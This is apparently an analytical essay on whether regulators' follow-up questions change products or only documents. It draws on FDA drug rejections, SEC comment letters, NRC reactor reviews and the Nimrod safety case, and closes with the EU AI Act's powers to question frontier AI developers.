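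The results of a trial like this depend heavily on how it is conducted, because many of the possible reactions were mild or subjective, such as nausea and itching. Staff who knew which volunteers had received the drug might record these reactions differently. Reanalysing the data cannot reliably remove this bias, and a well-written report may not reveal it. The FDA could find the problem because it sent inspectors to the site.

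Merck ran the trial again with 375 volunteers, each of whom was to receive three doses about five weeks apart. The FDA cancelled another advisory meeting, planned for March 2015, because it wanted to inspect more of the new trial's sites. In April, it refused the drug for the third time. Merck resubmitted in June, the advisory committee supported approval in November, and the FDA approved the drug on 15 December 2015.

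*Hypersensitivity incidence after sugammadex administration in healthy subjects* (Min and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the second allergy trial. Independent experts judged the suspected reactions without knowing which treatment each volunteer had received.

| Treatment | Volunteers | Confirmed hypersensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 76 | 1 (1%) |
| 4 mg per kg of body weight | 151 | 10 (7%) |
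| 16 mg per kg | 148 | 14 (9%) |

The higher dose is for emergencies in which the patient must start breathing again at once. Most of the reactions were mild, and reactions did not become more common with repeated doses. One of the 299 people who received sugammadex had anaphylaxis, a severe, potentially fatal allergic reaction, after the first dose.

The trial answered the question about repeated doses reasonably well, but it left the rate of anaphylaxis very uncertain. One case in 299 is 0.3%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 50. Narrowing this range would have required a much larger trial.

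The FDA dealt with the remaining risk through the label. Under the 2015 label, doctors should not give sugammadex to anyone known to be allergic to it. The label warns of anaphylaxis and gives the trial's figure of 0.3%. It also warns that some patients' hearts slowed severely within minutes of a dose, and in some cases stopped, and that the drug can briefly affect clotting tests.

It is hard to say whether this was worth a delay of more than seven years. American doctors got a careful measurement of the risk and a specific warning. But by 2015 anaesthetists in dozens of other countries had been using the drug for years, and their reports could reveal rare reactions that a trial of a few hundred people would miss. The FDA had good reason for the second refusal, because it had asked for a specific piece of evidence and could not trust what it received. The four years before the first resubmission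 and the need to run the same kind of trial twice contributed at least as much to the delay.

### How often does a first application fail?

Sacks, Shamsuddin and colleagues, most of them FDA staff, studied 302 applications for drugs with new active ingredients, all first submitted between 2000 and 2012 (*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs*, JAMA, 2014). The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and refused the other 151. It later approved 71 of the refused drugs, a median of 435 days after the first refusal.

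Common problems included uncertainty about the right dose (24 of the 151), trials that measured outcomes of doubtful value to patients (20), and worse results than existing treatments (20). In 17 cases the results differed between trials or between sites in the same trial.

The figures also show which kinds of weakness companies managed to repair:

| FDA's objections at the first refusal | Applications | Later approved |
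|---|---|---|
| Included effectiveness | 89 | 28 (31%) |
| Did not include effectiveness | 62 | 43 (69%) |
| Included safety | 80 | 37 (46%) |
| Did not include safety | 71 | 34 (48%) |

A safety objection made almost no difference to a drug's chance of later approval, while an effectiveness objection was associated with a much lower chance. One likely reason is that a company can often address a safety concern by collecting more data, lowering the dose or adding a warning, but can do little about a drug that does not work. The study cannot establish this, because companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons.

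Some drugs that the study counted as never approved were approved later. Sugammadex, for example, was first submitted in 2007 and approved only after the study appeared.

More recent figures use different denominators. The FDA said that 37 of the 50 new drugs it approved in 2024 (74%) had succeeded in their first review cycle. The comparable share in the JAMA sample is 151 of 222 (68%), so first-cycle success among approved drugs seems to have risen a little. RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters* cites an estimate by the consultancy Avalere that 37% of drugs and biological products received a complete response letter between 2018 and 2022.

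Since 2025 the FDA has released several hundred complete response letters. When it published the first batch, it said that most such letters concern safety and effectiveness, manufacturing, or bioequivalence (whether one product delivers the same amount of drug to the body as another). A new failure rate cannot be calculated from these releases, because they leave out every application that succeeded at the first attempt. The first batch is also not representative of failed applications, because it covers only drugs that the FDA later approved.

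The FDA thinks too many first reviews end in refusal. According to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*, the agency's plans for the next fee agreement include an outside assessment of how it communicates with companies during the first cycle, to reduce the number of complete response letters.

### What companies leave out

For most of the time since 2008, the FDA kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors, doctors and patients depended on whatever the company chose to announce.

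In 2015, FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie compared 61 complete response letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the agency gave 687 reasons for its refusals and that the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and 13 press releases mentioned none of the FDA's reasons.

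The FDA usually cites a narrower figure: companies' press releases left out 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness. The releases mentioned 52 of the 341 concerns.

These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they give every reason equal weight. The average letter contained about 11 reasons, and a company could fairly leave minor ones out of a short announcement. Some omissions are harder to excuse. In 32 letters the FDA asked for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness, and 13 of the companies did not mention the request. In seven letters it reported a higher death rate among people who took the drug, and only one company told the public.

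When a company announces a refusal in a press release and gives one harmless reason, it appears to have explained the refusal, so investors may not assume the worst about what it left out, as in theory they should. The press release resembles an evasive answer to a regulator, except that it is addressed to the public. Only the FDA could correct the impression, and it considered itself bound to say nothing.

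### The dispute over publishing the letters

On 10 July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024 into a public database. The letters were already public, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, but readers had to look for them in the file of each approved drug.

On 4 September, the FDA released 89 letters about drugs it had not approved. Some of the applications for these drugs were still pending, and companies had withdrawn others. The FDA promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them, with trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details removed.

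Publishing the letters lets anyone compare a company's account of a refusal with the regulator's. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that investors could cite discrepancies between the two in lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to be candid even if few people read the letters. Some have changed their behaviour. When the FDA refused Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disease in February 2026, the company published the letter alongside its own announcement, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. However, nobody seems to have repeated the 2015 comparison on the new letters, so there is no good measure of how much companies' announcements have improved.

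Other applicants can also learn from the letters which weaknesses to avoid. The FDA emphasises this benefit, but they may learn to write what reviewers like without improving their drugs or trials.

Companies object that the letters contain information they paid for. On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm argued that competitors could use a published letter to avoid mistakes that had lost the applicant months of work, and that bad publicity might lead a company to give up on a drug it could have repaired (Dickos and Butler, 2026, *CRL Release Update*). It also argued that the releases broke federal law and the FDA's own regulations, which keep even the existence of an unapproved application confidential unless it is already public. Of 127 published letters on unapproved drugs, at least 36 concerned applications not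 previously disclosed.

The letters also give only the FDA's side. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*, Capricor Therapeutics said the agency had published its letter without warning and misinterpreted its data.

The petition asks the FDA to notify a company before publishing its rejection letter and give it ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. It also argues that the agency should stop publishing the letters immediately.

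In *Complete Response Letters*, the page introducing its database, the FDA cites freedom-of-information law and the drug statute as its authority to publish the letters. It argues that redaction protects trade secrets, and that patients and doctors have a strong interest in knowing why it refused a drug. The argument about patients is persuasive, particularly where a letter reports deaths that the company did not mention. The legal position is weaker because, as CSPI (2026), a consumer group that Lurie now leads, noted, the FDA had earlier held that it would have to change its regulations before it could release letters on unapproved drugs.

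European practice suggests that regulators need not keep the existence of an application secret. The EMA publishes a monthly list of the medicines it is evaluating, identified by active ingredient, and issues reports on applications that it refuses or that companies withdraw.

Redacting the letters takes a lot of work, which may hinder publication as much as the law does. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, later said he had decided against publishing them because of the staff it would take, not because companies objected. Giving companies advance notice would add to that work, but it would probably also catch some mistakes.

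The FDA stopped releasing new letters in April 2026, after the petition, but didn't confirm this until July. It posted 14 more on 10 July, days after confirming the stop, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). A government spokesperson then told Fierce Biotech that publication would continue and that the agency had been strengthening its redaction process.

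The agency also planned a new rule to support the policy, which would end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential and give the FDA's commissioner more discretion to release letters. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, reported that the FDA intended to publish a proposal in October 2026, but that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. The FDA must normally take public comments on a proposal before it can issue a final rule.

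On 2 October the FDA restated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), and again cited the 85% figure. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing complete response letters again. A company that is refused approval now cannot be sure whether anyone outside the FDA will be able to check its account of the reasons.

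## Does repeated questioning improve the substance or only the wording?

The FDA's doubts about sugammadex led Merck to run new trials, so questioning clearly produced new evidence there. The effect is rarely so easy to see. Usually a regulator asks questions, the company revises its documents, and the regulator approves the product. This sequence does not show whether the questions made the product safer, because the company may have changed only the documents.

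### Why eventual approval proves little

Suppose 100 companies apply for approval, 60 with sound products and 40 with weak ones. No company changes its product, but in each review cycle the regulator sends difficult questions, and half of the remaining weak applicants withdraw because answering would cost too much.

| Stage | Sound products | Weak products | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
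| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After one cycle | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| After two cycles | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| After three cycles | 60 | 5 | 92% |

The remaining products are much better on average than the original 100, although the questions have not improved any of them. The questions drove weak applicants away, which is useful, but a large application fee might have done the same. The figures are therefore no evidence that the content of the questions mattered. Similarly, some of the drugs that the FDA first refused and later approved may have been sound from the start.

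Regulators may also tire or make mistakes. If reviewers have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a weak product in each cycle, an applicant that resubmits it unchanged has a 67% chance of approval within five cycles. And if the product does improve, it might have done so without the questions, because the company's engineers keep working and other people publish research in the meantime.

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by comparing companies that a regulator questioned with similar companies that it did not. They can also trace a change, such as a new test, to a particular question.

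### What happens after an SEC comment letter?

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers the best comparison. Its staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If they find a problem, they send a comment letter, and the company has to keep responding until the staff are satisfied. The SEC then publishes the correspondence. *The SEC Filing Review Process* (Cunningham and Leidner, 2022) surveys 80 research papers on these reviews.

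Companies that receive letters tend to be less profitable and more complex than other companies, with smaller auditors and weaker governance. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore not separate the effect of the letter from the reasons for sending it.

Johnston and Petacchi (2017) found in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* that just over 17% of the cases in their sample led to an immediate amended filing, often with revised financial statements or footnotes. In the other cases, the company might have promised to change future filings or persuaded the SEC that the original was correct.

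Investors also seemed better informed after the SEC resolved a review. Part of the margin that share dealers charge protects them against traders who know more than they do, and that part fell. Share prices responded more strongly to reported earnings, which suggests that investors found the figures more credible. Johnston and Petacchi checked whether the companies had simply started to volunteer more information at the same time, and found no evidence of this.

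These results support the view that the letters improved more than wording. *The Effect of a Risk Securities Exchange Commission Comment Letter* (Papa, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017) also found better disclosure and better-informed investors after SEC reviews. But Ryans (2021) found that most of the gain in earnings credibility came from letters that investors had largely ignored. If letters worked by exposing serious problems, the important ones should have had the larger effect.

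Publishing the regulator's questions may account for some of the benefit. Until 2004 the SEC did not routinely release comment letters, and its decision to do so was unexpected, according to researchers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. *Does the SEC's Public Disclosure of its Oversight Actions Matter?* used letters written before the change and found that markets responded more strongly to earnings released during a review if the letters were public. Shareholders and directors who can read the questions can also press the company for answers.

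### Did risk disclosures become more specific?

Since 2005 the SEC has required companies to describe their most significant risks in a separate section of the annual report. Critics have long called these sections generic, so they are a good place to look for a change in substance.

Papa and colleagues compared 208 companies that received a letter about their risk section between 2012 and 2016 with 197 similar companies that did not. They measured how much each group changed, so that a trend affecting both would cancel out. They estimated that a letter lengthened the risk section by 9.88% and shortened the whole annual report by 2.77%. Financial analysts' errors in forecasting earnings also fell by 1%, but the change in the amount of text did not explain this improvement, and the added text may have been too generic to help.

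Length is a crude measure, since a company can make a risk section more useful by shortening it. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) uses a better measure, the amount of language specific to a company. It excludes language that the company shares with its industry or with companies in general.

They found that companies that had received no letter changed their risk sections more if the SEC had commented on the risk sections of the industry leader, a close rival or many competitors. After a letter to the industry leader, these companies also disclosed more company-specific information. Bills and colleagues found that letters also affect other clients of the same audit firm, including their footnotes on goodwill (the amount paid for an acquired business beyond the value of its identifiable assets).

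Through this spillover, one good question can influence many companies. The spillover could also cause a comparison like Papa and colleagues' to underestimate the effect of a letter, because some companies in the comparison group will have reacted to letters sent to others.

Brown and colleagues also found that more specific disclosure made a company less likely to receive SEC comments on its risk section later. This gives companies a reason to be specific, but there is also evidence of an opposite incentive, because companies with more standardised risk sections are less likely to receive comment letters. It is also unclear how much investors learn from the added detail, since a sentence can be unique to a company without showing how large a risk is.

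General rules seem to have less effect on boilerplate. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality with a Multidimensional Text Analysis* (2026) examined a reform of risk-disclosure rules. After the reform, companies wrote more, updated more of their old text and linked risks more closely to their strategies. A score for relevance rose from 0.213 to 0.268. But companies' use of boilerplate hardly changed, and their descriptions of the risks remained abstract and formulaic.

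In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary from any company whose risk section exceeded 15 pages. Some companies just above the limit shortened their sections to avoid writing the summary. This complied with the rule but did not necessarily tell investors anything more about the companies' risks.

### Asking for facts instead of descriptions

The SEC got better results when it asked about something more definite than a risk. Large companies must report results for each major part of their business, called a segment. Papa and colleagues cite Wang (2016), who found that companies reported more segments after receiving letters about segment reporting, and that analysts' forecasts became more accurate. A new segment gives investors figures that the company had previously combined with others.

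Letters about tax may have changed companies' behaviour. Companies that receive them tend to avoid tax aggressively, and do so less afterwards. Some of this could be a return to normal after an unusual year, but if the letters led companies to pay more tax, that is a much more substantial response than rewriting a paragraph. However, Ehinger (2020) found that analysts' forecasts of companies' tax rates became less accurate after companies changed their tax disclosures in response to letters. The changes might have revealed uncertainty that analysts had not known about, or they might have confused them.

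Companies usually do what the SEC asks. In the risk letters that Papa and colleagues read, the SEC mainly asked companies to revise the discussion of risk in future filings. A company could therefore comply without changing how it managed the underlying risks.

### Do further rounds help?

According to Audit Analytics' *Longest Comment Letter Conversations*, the average SEC review in 2014 involved 3.9 letters and took 48 days, down from 5 letters and 86 days in 2010. A single exchange takes three letters (a comment, a reply and a closing letter), so many reviews probably ended after one exchange. The longest review, of the mortgage insurer Radian Group, began in 2008 and ran to 33 letters over 396 days.

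These studies do not show what a second round adds to the first. Companies with serious problems get more follow-up questions and also have more to correct, so a link between the number of letters and the number of corrections would be weak evidence that the extra letters caused the corrections. An exchange may also run long because the company resists the SEC's comments, and companies represented by former SEC lawyers seem to resist more.

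Some evidence suggests that SEC staff keep pursuing answers that are hard to understand. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters* (2019) summarises a study by Cassell, Cunningham and Lisic. Less readable replies went with longer waits for the next SEC letter, and with more restatements and amendments. The researchers controlled for the readability of the SEC's letter and the number of comments in it. They acknowledged that some companies might write obscurely because they have something to hide, in which case the obscure answer would be a sign of the problem rather than its cause.

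More questions can also do harm if they distract reviewers. Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020) found that the SEC was more likely to have missed an error in a company's financial reporting when its letter to the company asked about business with countries the US government considers state sponsors of terrorism. Letters about other risks did not have a similar effect. An agency with limited staff therefore needs to consider which question it will have to drop to ask another.

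Li reviewed the research in *Determinants and Consequences of SEC Comment Letters* and concluded that the letters can improve financial reporting, but also increase audit fees and insider trading. Li called for more precise ways to measure the effects of different types of review.

### How much does a company report resemble a safety case?

In both SEC filings and safety cases, a company describes its own risks to a regulator that knows less about them and can check only part of the text. The SEC evidence is therefore useful for judging whether questions can make a company's writing more specific.

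SEC letters provide little evidence about whether questions can uncover a hazard that a company would rather not mention. A company has reason to list every risk it can think of in a risk section, because warning investors helps protect it from lawsuits. In a safety case, the company is arguing that the risks are acceptably low, so it is tempted to leave some out.

The SEC also does not have to decide whether a company's products are safe or whether its shares are a good investment. A company with a questionable annual report can usually keep trading while it answers the SEC's questions. Its earnings soon show whether analysts' forecasts were right, whereas a mistake about a rare disaster can stay hidden. Better forecasts after a letter are encouraging, but do not show that a similar exchange would prevent accidents.

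### Thousands of questions about nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and nuclear waste storage, is a closer comparison because its reviewers judge safety before they approve anything. They send applicants "requests for additional information". Each one should contain a question, an explanation of why the information already supplied is deficient, and the regulation the applicant must meet, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Use of Requests for Additional Information* (2021).

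The numbers can be enormous. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) lists the questions that the NRC had asked about each reactor design by November 2017. These are the seven designs that companies submitted between 1987 and 2007:

| Design | Questions | Outcome by November 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| System 80+ | 532 | Certified in 1997 |
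| ABWR | 2,317 | Certified in 1997 |
| AP600 | 5,005 | Certified in 1999 |
| AP1000 | 7,022 | Certified in 2011 |
| ESBWR | 7,345 | Certified in 2014 |
| U.S. EPR | 8,055 | Review suspended in 2015 |
| U.S. APWR | 9,044 | Still under review, slowed at the applicant's request |

The two designs that received the most questions were the only two without certificates. A study of only certified designs would therefore leave out the cases with the most questioning, as in the example of the 100 companies. The figures do not show whether the questions exposed weaknesses in those designs or whether the companies slowed down for commercial reasons.

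The institute represents the nuclear industry and wants cheaper reviews. It argued that newer designs were safer and should have needed fewer questions. It also complained that NRC staff had asked for information they had already agreed was in the application, and that applicants often waited months to hear whether an answer was good enough. Some requests cited only a general rule about what an application must contain, so applicants had to guess what would satisfy the reviewer.

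Government auditors were milder: GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017) found that the companies it interviewed were generally satisfied with the NRC's process for requesting information. But it also found that staff sometimes did not follow their guidance and that applicants did not always understand what the NRC expected. The offices that sent the requests had no full count of those issued in the previous five years. Ten years earlier, GAO's *Nuclear Energy* had found that the NRC lacked a way to avoid unnecessarily asking several applicants for information.

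Since 2016 the NRC has expected reviewers to draft their safety evaluation before they question an applicant, leaving "holes" where they lack information, and then to ask only for what would fill a hole. In 2017 an NRC team audited 32 letters and emails containing such requests. Few had needed a second round, and those that did usually needed it because the applicant's first answers were not sufficient for a decision. The final safety evaluations reflected most of the answers.

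This shows that reviewers used the answers, but not that the answers changed anything in a plant. An applicant might have redesigned a pump, rerun an analysis or only explained the original design more clearly. The drafts could have provided some of the missing evidence by showing what reviewers believed before and after each answer, but the auditors found that staff usually had not kept them or could not easily retrieve them. The sample was also small, and the auditors were checking the work of their own divisions.

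In fiscal year 2020 the NRC issued 293 information requests about spent-fuel storage and closed 59, according to figures compiled by the inspector general. The NRC counts a request as closed only when it finishes the safety evaluation or environmental review, so applicants may already have answered requests that were still open. The number of closed requests therefore measures completed licensing work rather than the quality of the answers.

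The inspector general found the process effective and efficient overall, but staff disagreed about which questions were worth asking. Auditors asked 25 of them whether they would send a question about a requirement that mattered little for safety. Fifteen said they would, six said they would not, and four were unsure. Some project managers thought technical reviewers asked questions out of curiosity.

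Managers in the spent-fuel division must now approve any second round of questions. This may prevent repetitive questions, but if most second rounds follow an inadequate answer, the rule also makes it harder for reviewers to ask the questions they most need to ask. The NRC has also replaced some written questions with visits in which staff examine the applicant's engineering documents directly. The Nuclear Energy Institute thought this reduced the number of questions but was not sure it saved money.

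Other reforms concern the questions themselves. NRC's *Request for Additional Information Job Aid* tells reviewers to explain why an issue matters for safety but not to supply the answer. This is good advice because an applicant that knows the desired answer can copy it whether or not it is true. NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021) added a separate procedure for asking an applicant to confirm information. A confirmation puts the applicant's statement on record, but it is unlikely to reveal anything the reviewer did not already suspect.

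NRC reviewers may soon have less time to question applicants repeatedly. The NRC says an executive order requires it to write fixed deadlines for licensing decisions into its regulations. As with drug reviews, the effect will depend largely on whether staff can refuse an application if the answers are still inadequate at the deadline.

### Nimrod: a safety case that nobody challenged

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on an exposed part of a duct carrying very hot air from the engines.

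The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case listed a fire hazard involving the duct as Hazard H73, but nobody had properly assessed it.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of them it recommended only further work. According to the review, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ's representatives had not read the reports and, in the review's judgement, failed to ask any intelligent questions.

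The project team then dealt with the open hazards itself. It classified H73 as "tolerable", which the review found plainly wrong. The team had closed the hazard by relabelling it, without changing the aircraft or obtaining evidence to justify the new label. It also missed a warning from outside the safety case, the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork. They had little reason to look for a design flaw or to doubt a document that confirmed their belief.

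Someone at the handover meeting could have exposed the weakness simply by asking how many hazards were still open and what evidence would close each one. An honest answer would have shown that the work was unfinished. The project team would still have needed to insist on the evidence, since it later closed H73 badly despite having a list of the open hazards.

### What kinds of question changed tests or designs?

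Questions led to new tests when companies could not answer them by rewriting their applications, because the results needed did not yet exist. Two examples are how people react to repeated doses of sugammadex and whether thermal runaway would spread through an installed 787 battery.

Requests for a fuller description, such as the SEC's letters about risk, mostly produced longer descriptions, but the SEC's letters about segments produced new figures. Similarly, BAE Systems could have answered a request to "expand the discussion of fire risk" from the Nimrod's duct with another page of text. Its engineers would have had to examine the aircraft if the request had been for the duct's surface temperature, every recorded fuel leak nearby and a demonstration that leaking fuel could not reach exposed metal.

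A well-chosen question is not enough if the company can proceed without a satisfactory answer, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX's rudder cable. Most of these examples come from investigations of failures or unusually long disputes, so they are better evidence of how questions can work than of how often they do.

Regulators could measure this more directly by recording, before they send a question, what they believe and which test, design or decision the answer might change. After the reply, someone who did not write the question could check what changed. If a regulator has more worthwhile follow-up questions than its staff can pursue, it could also choose at random which ones to ask, then compare the outcomes with and without a follow-up. That would separate the effect of a follow-up from the reasons for asking it, which has been difficult in research on SEC letters.

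## What can governments require frontier AI developers to answer?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has empowered the European Commission to make developers of general-purpose AI models answer its questions, and to fine those that mislead it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranked these powers, which the Commission's AI Office exercises, among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The AI Office can ask a developer follow-up questions, much as the FAA or FDA does with an applicant. But it is usually asking about models already on sale, and a bad answer does not take them off the market.

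### From conversation to fine

The Commission can put increasing pressure on a developer:

| Step | What the Commission can do | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Discuss informally how the developer manages risk | None |
| Structured dialogue | Raise concerns before it uses a formal power | 91, 92 and 93 |
| Information request | Demand documents and explanations | 91 |
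| Model access | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | 92 |
| Corrective measures | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 |

The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues since August 2025, when developers' obligations began but the Commission could not yet enforce them. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient.

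The Commission does not have to hold a structured dialogue, so a developer cannot insist on one to gain time. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a serious risk during a dialogue about corrective measures, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compared this to settlements in EU competition cases. He also warned that if the first dialogues ended in vague, non-binding assurances, developers would conclude that such assurances were enough.

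If the information a developer provides under Article 91 is insufficient, the Commission may take the stronger step of conducting its own evaluation of the model under Article 92.

### What must a request contain?

The European Commission's *Article 91*, part of its online edition of the Act, lists what every information request must include:

- its legal basis
- its purpose
- the information the Commission wants
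- a deadline
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

The Commission can ask for documents that the Act already requires developers to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Article 91 does not limit the number of requests. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can ask the Commission to send a request.

The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers must answer, and the company remains responsible for its lawyers' errors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its site WSGR Data Advisor, recommends that developers prepare for requests by arranging legal review and accuracy checks. These precautions should prevent some false statements but may also remove candid ones.

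Article 91 does not let the Commission choose which of the company's engineers will answer. Employees' doubts might therefore never reach the Commission, just as Boeing employees' doubts about MCAS on the 737 MAX never reached the FAA. The AI Office's whistleblower tool partly addresses this by letting employees raise such doubts themselves.

A developer that needs more time must apply before the deadline and give reasons. Before agreeing, the Commission must consider whether the delay could harm its investigation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which reproduces the detailed rules.

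### Simple requests and binding decisions

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, which uses the same phrase, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for giving an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission instead demands the information by formal decision, the company must answer fully and on time.

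Article 91 makes no such distinction and obliges the developer to supply whatever the Commission requests. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the developer then risks a fine for not answering. A developer might therefore gain some time by ignoring the first request.

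Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches its obligations, fails to comply with an information request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The ceiling of 3% or €15 million applies in all these cases. Christoph gave a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to comply with information requests, but those figures match Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems.

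The word "incomplete" matters because boilerplate and evasive answers are often true. A rule against false statements would not cover them, but the Commission could argue that they leave out information it requested. This argument will be stronger if the request specified that information precisely.

Even the maximum fine may not deter every false answer. A 3% fine can reach the $2 billion needed in the earlier example only if the developer's annual turnover exceeds roughly $67 billion.

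### Testing the model as well as asking about it

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will evaluate models and conduct proceedings that may end in a fine. It came into force on 10 August.

If the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means and a time limit. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and access to the computers that run it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the developer may not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

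The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see which tests they ran and prepare its next model for those tests.

Before it appoints an outside expert, the Commission must check for shared ownership, staff or resources, and for contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. These checks should prevent the conflict of interest that affected Boeing's representatives. They could also exclude some of the people who know frontier models best, and Christoph noted that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess them.

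The Commission must send a developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can impose a fine. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. An information request restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. A developer therefore gains less by answering slowly than Boeing did in the rudder-cable dispute.

The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information, but the rules on closing and reopening apply to formal proceedings, not to individual information requests. Article 91 does not require the Commission to record whether an answer was adequate or why, something the FAA does when it concludes an issue paper.

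### What developers already submit

The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer gives the AI Office a framework that describes how it manages systemic risks. It must also submit a Model Report for each model it releases, normally by the time of release. The report has to include:

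- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed
- the results of its risk assessments, with randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from its tests
- a description of its safeguards and security measures

This is close to a safety case. Stating the conditions under which the justification fails addresses a common weakness in such cases. The random samples also help, because a developer cannot choose only the most reassuring ones.

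Signatories must also report serious incidents. The deadline for an initial report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days.

However, developers do not need the AI Office to approve a Model Report before they release the model. The Office also relies heavily on what developers say about themselves. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

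The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and that other developers can expect more requests for information. This gives companies a reason to sign. But a signature is weak evidence of safety, so the Commission should still ask signatories follow-up questions about doubtful reports.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Some accounts date them to 26 August, when Euractiv published confirmation from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

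Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission did not write to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. Their informal answers may have made a formal request unnecessary.

She described several subjects:

- how developers protect their models, both digitally and physically, from theft by people or by AI
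- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission also sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies, asking how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its earlier informal questions about copyright.

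Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote that supervision had been very cooperative before August, but that the requests showed the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which sets out their extra duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

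If the questions were as broad as Virkkunen's summary, developers could have answered many of them with general descriptions of their policies. Research on SEC letters suggests that broad questions mostly produce longer descriptions. They are still reasonable in a first round, because the AI Office needs to learn what each developer does before it can ask about specific weaknesses.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

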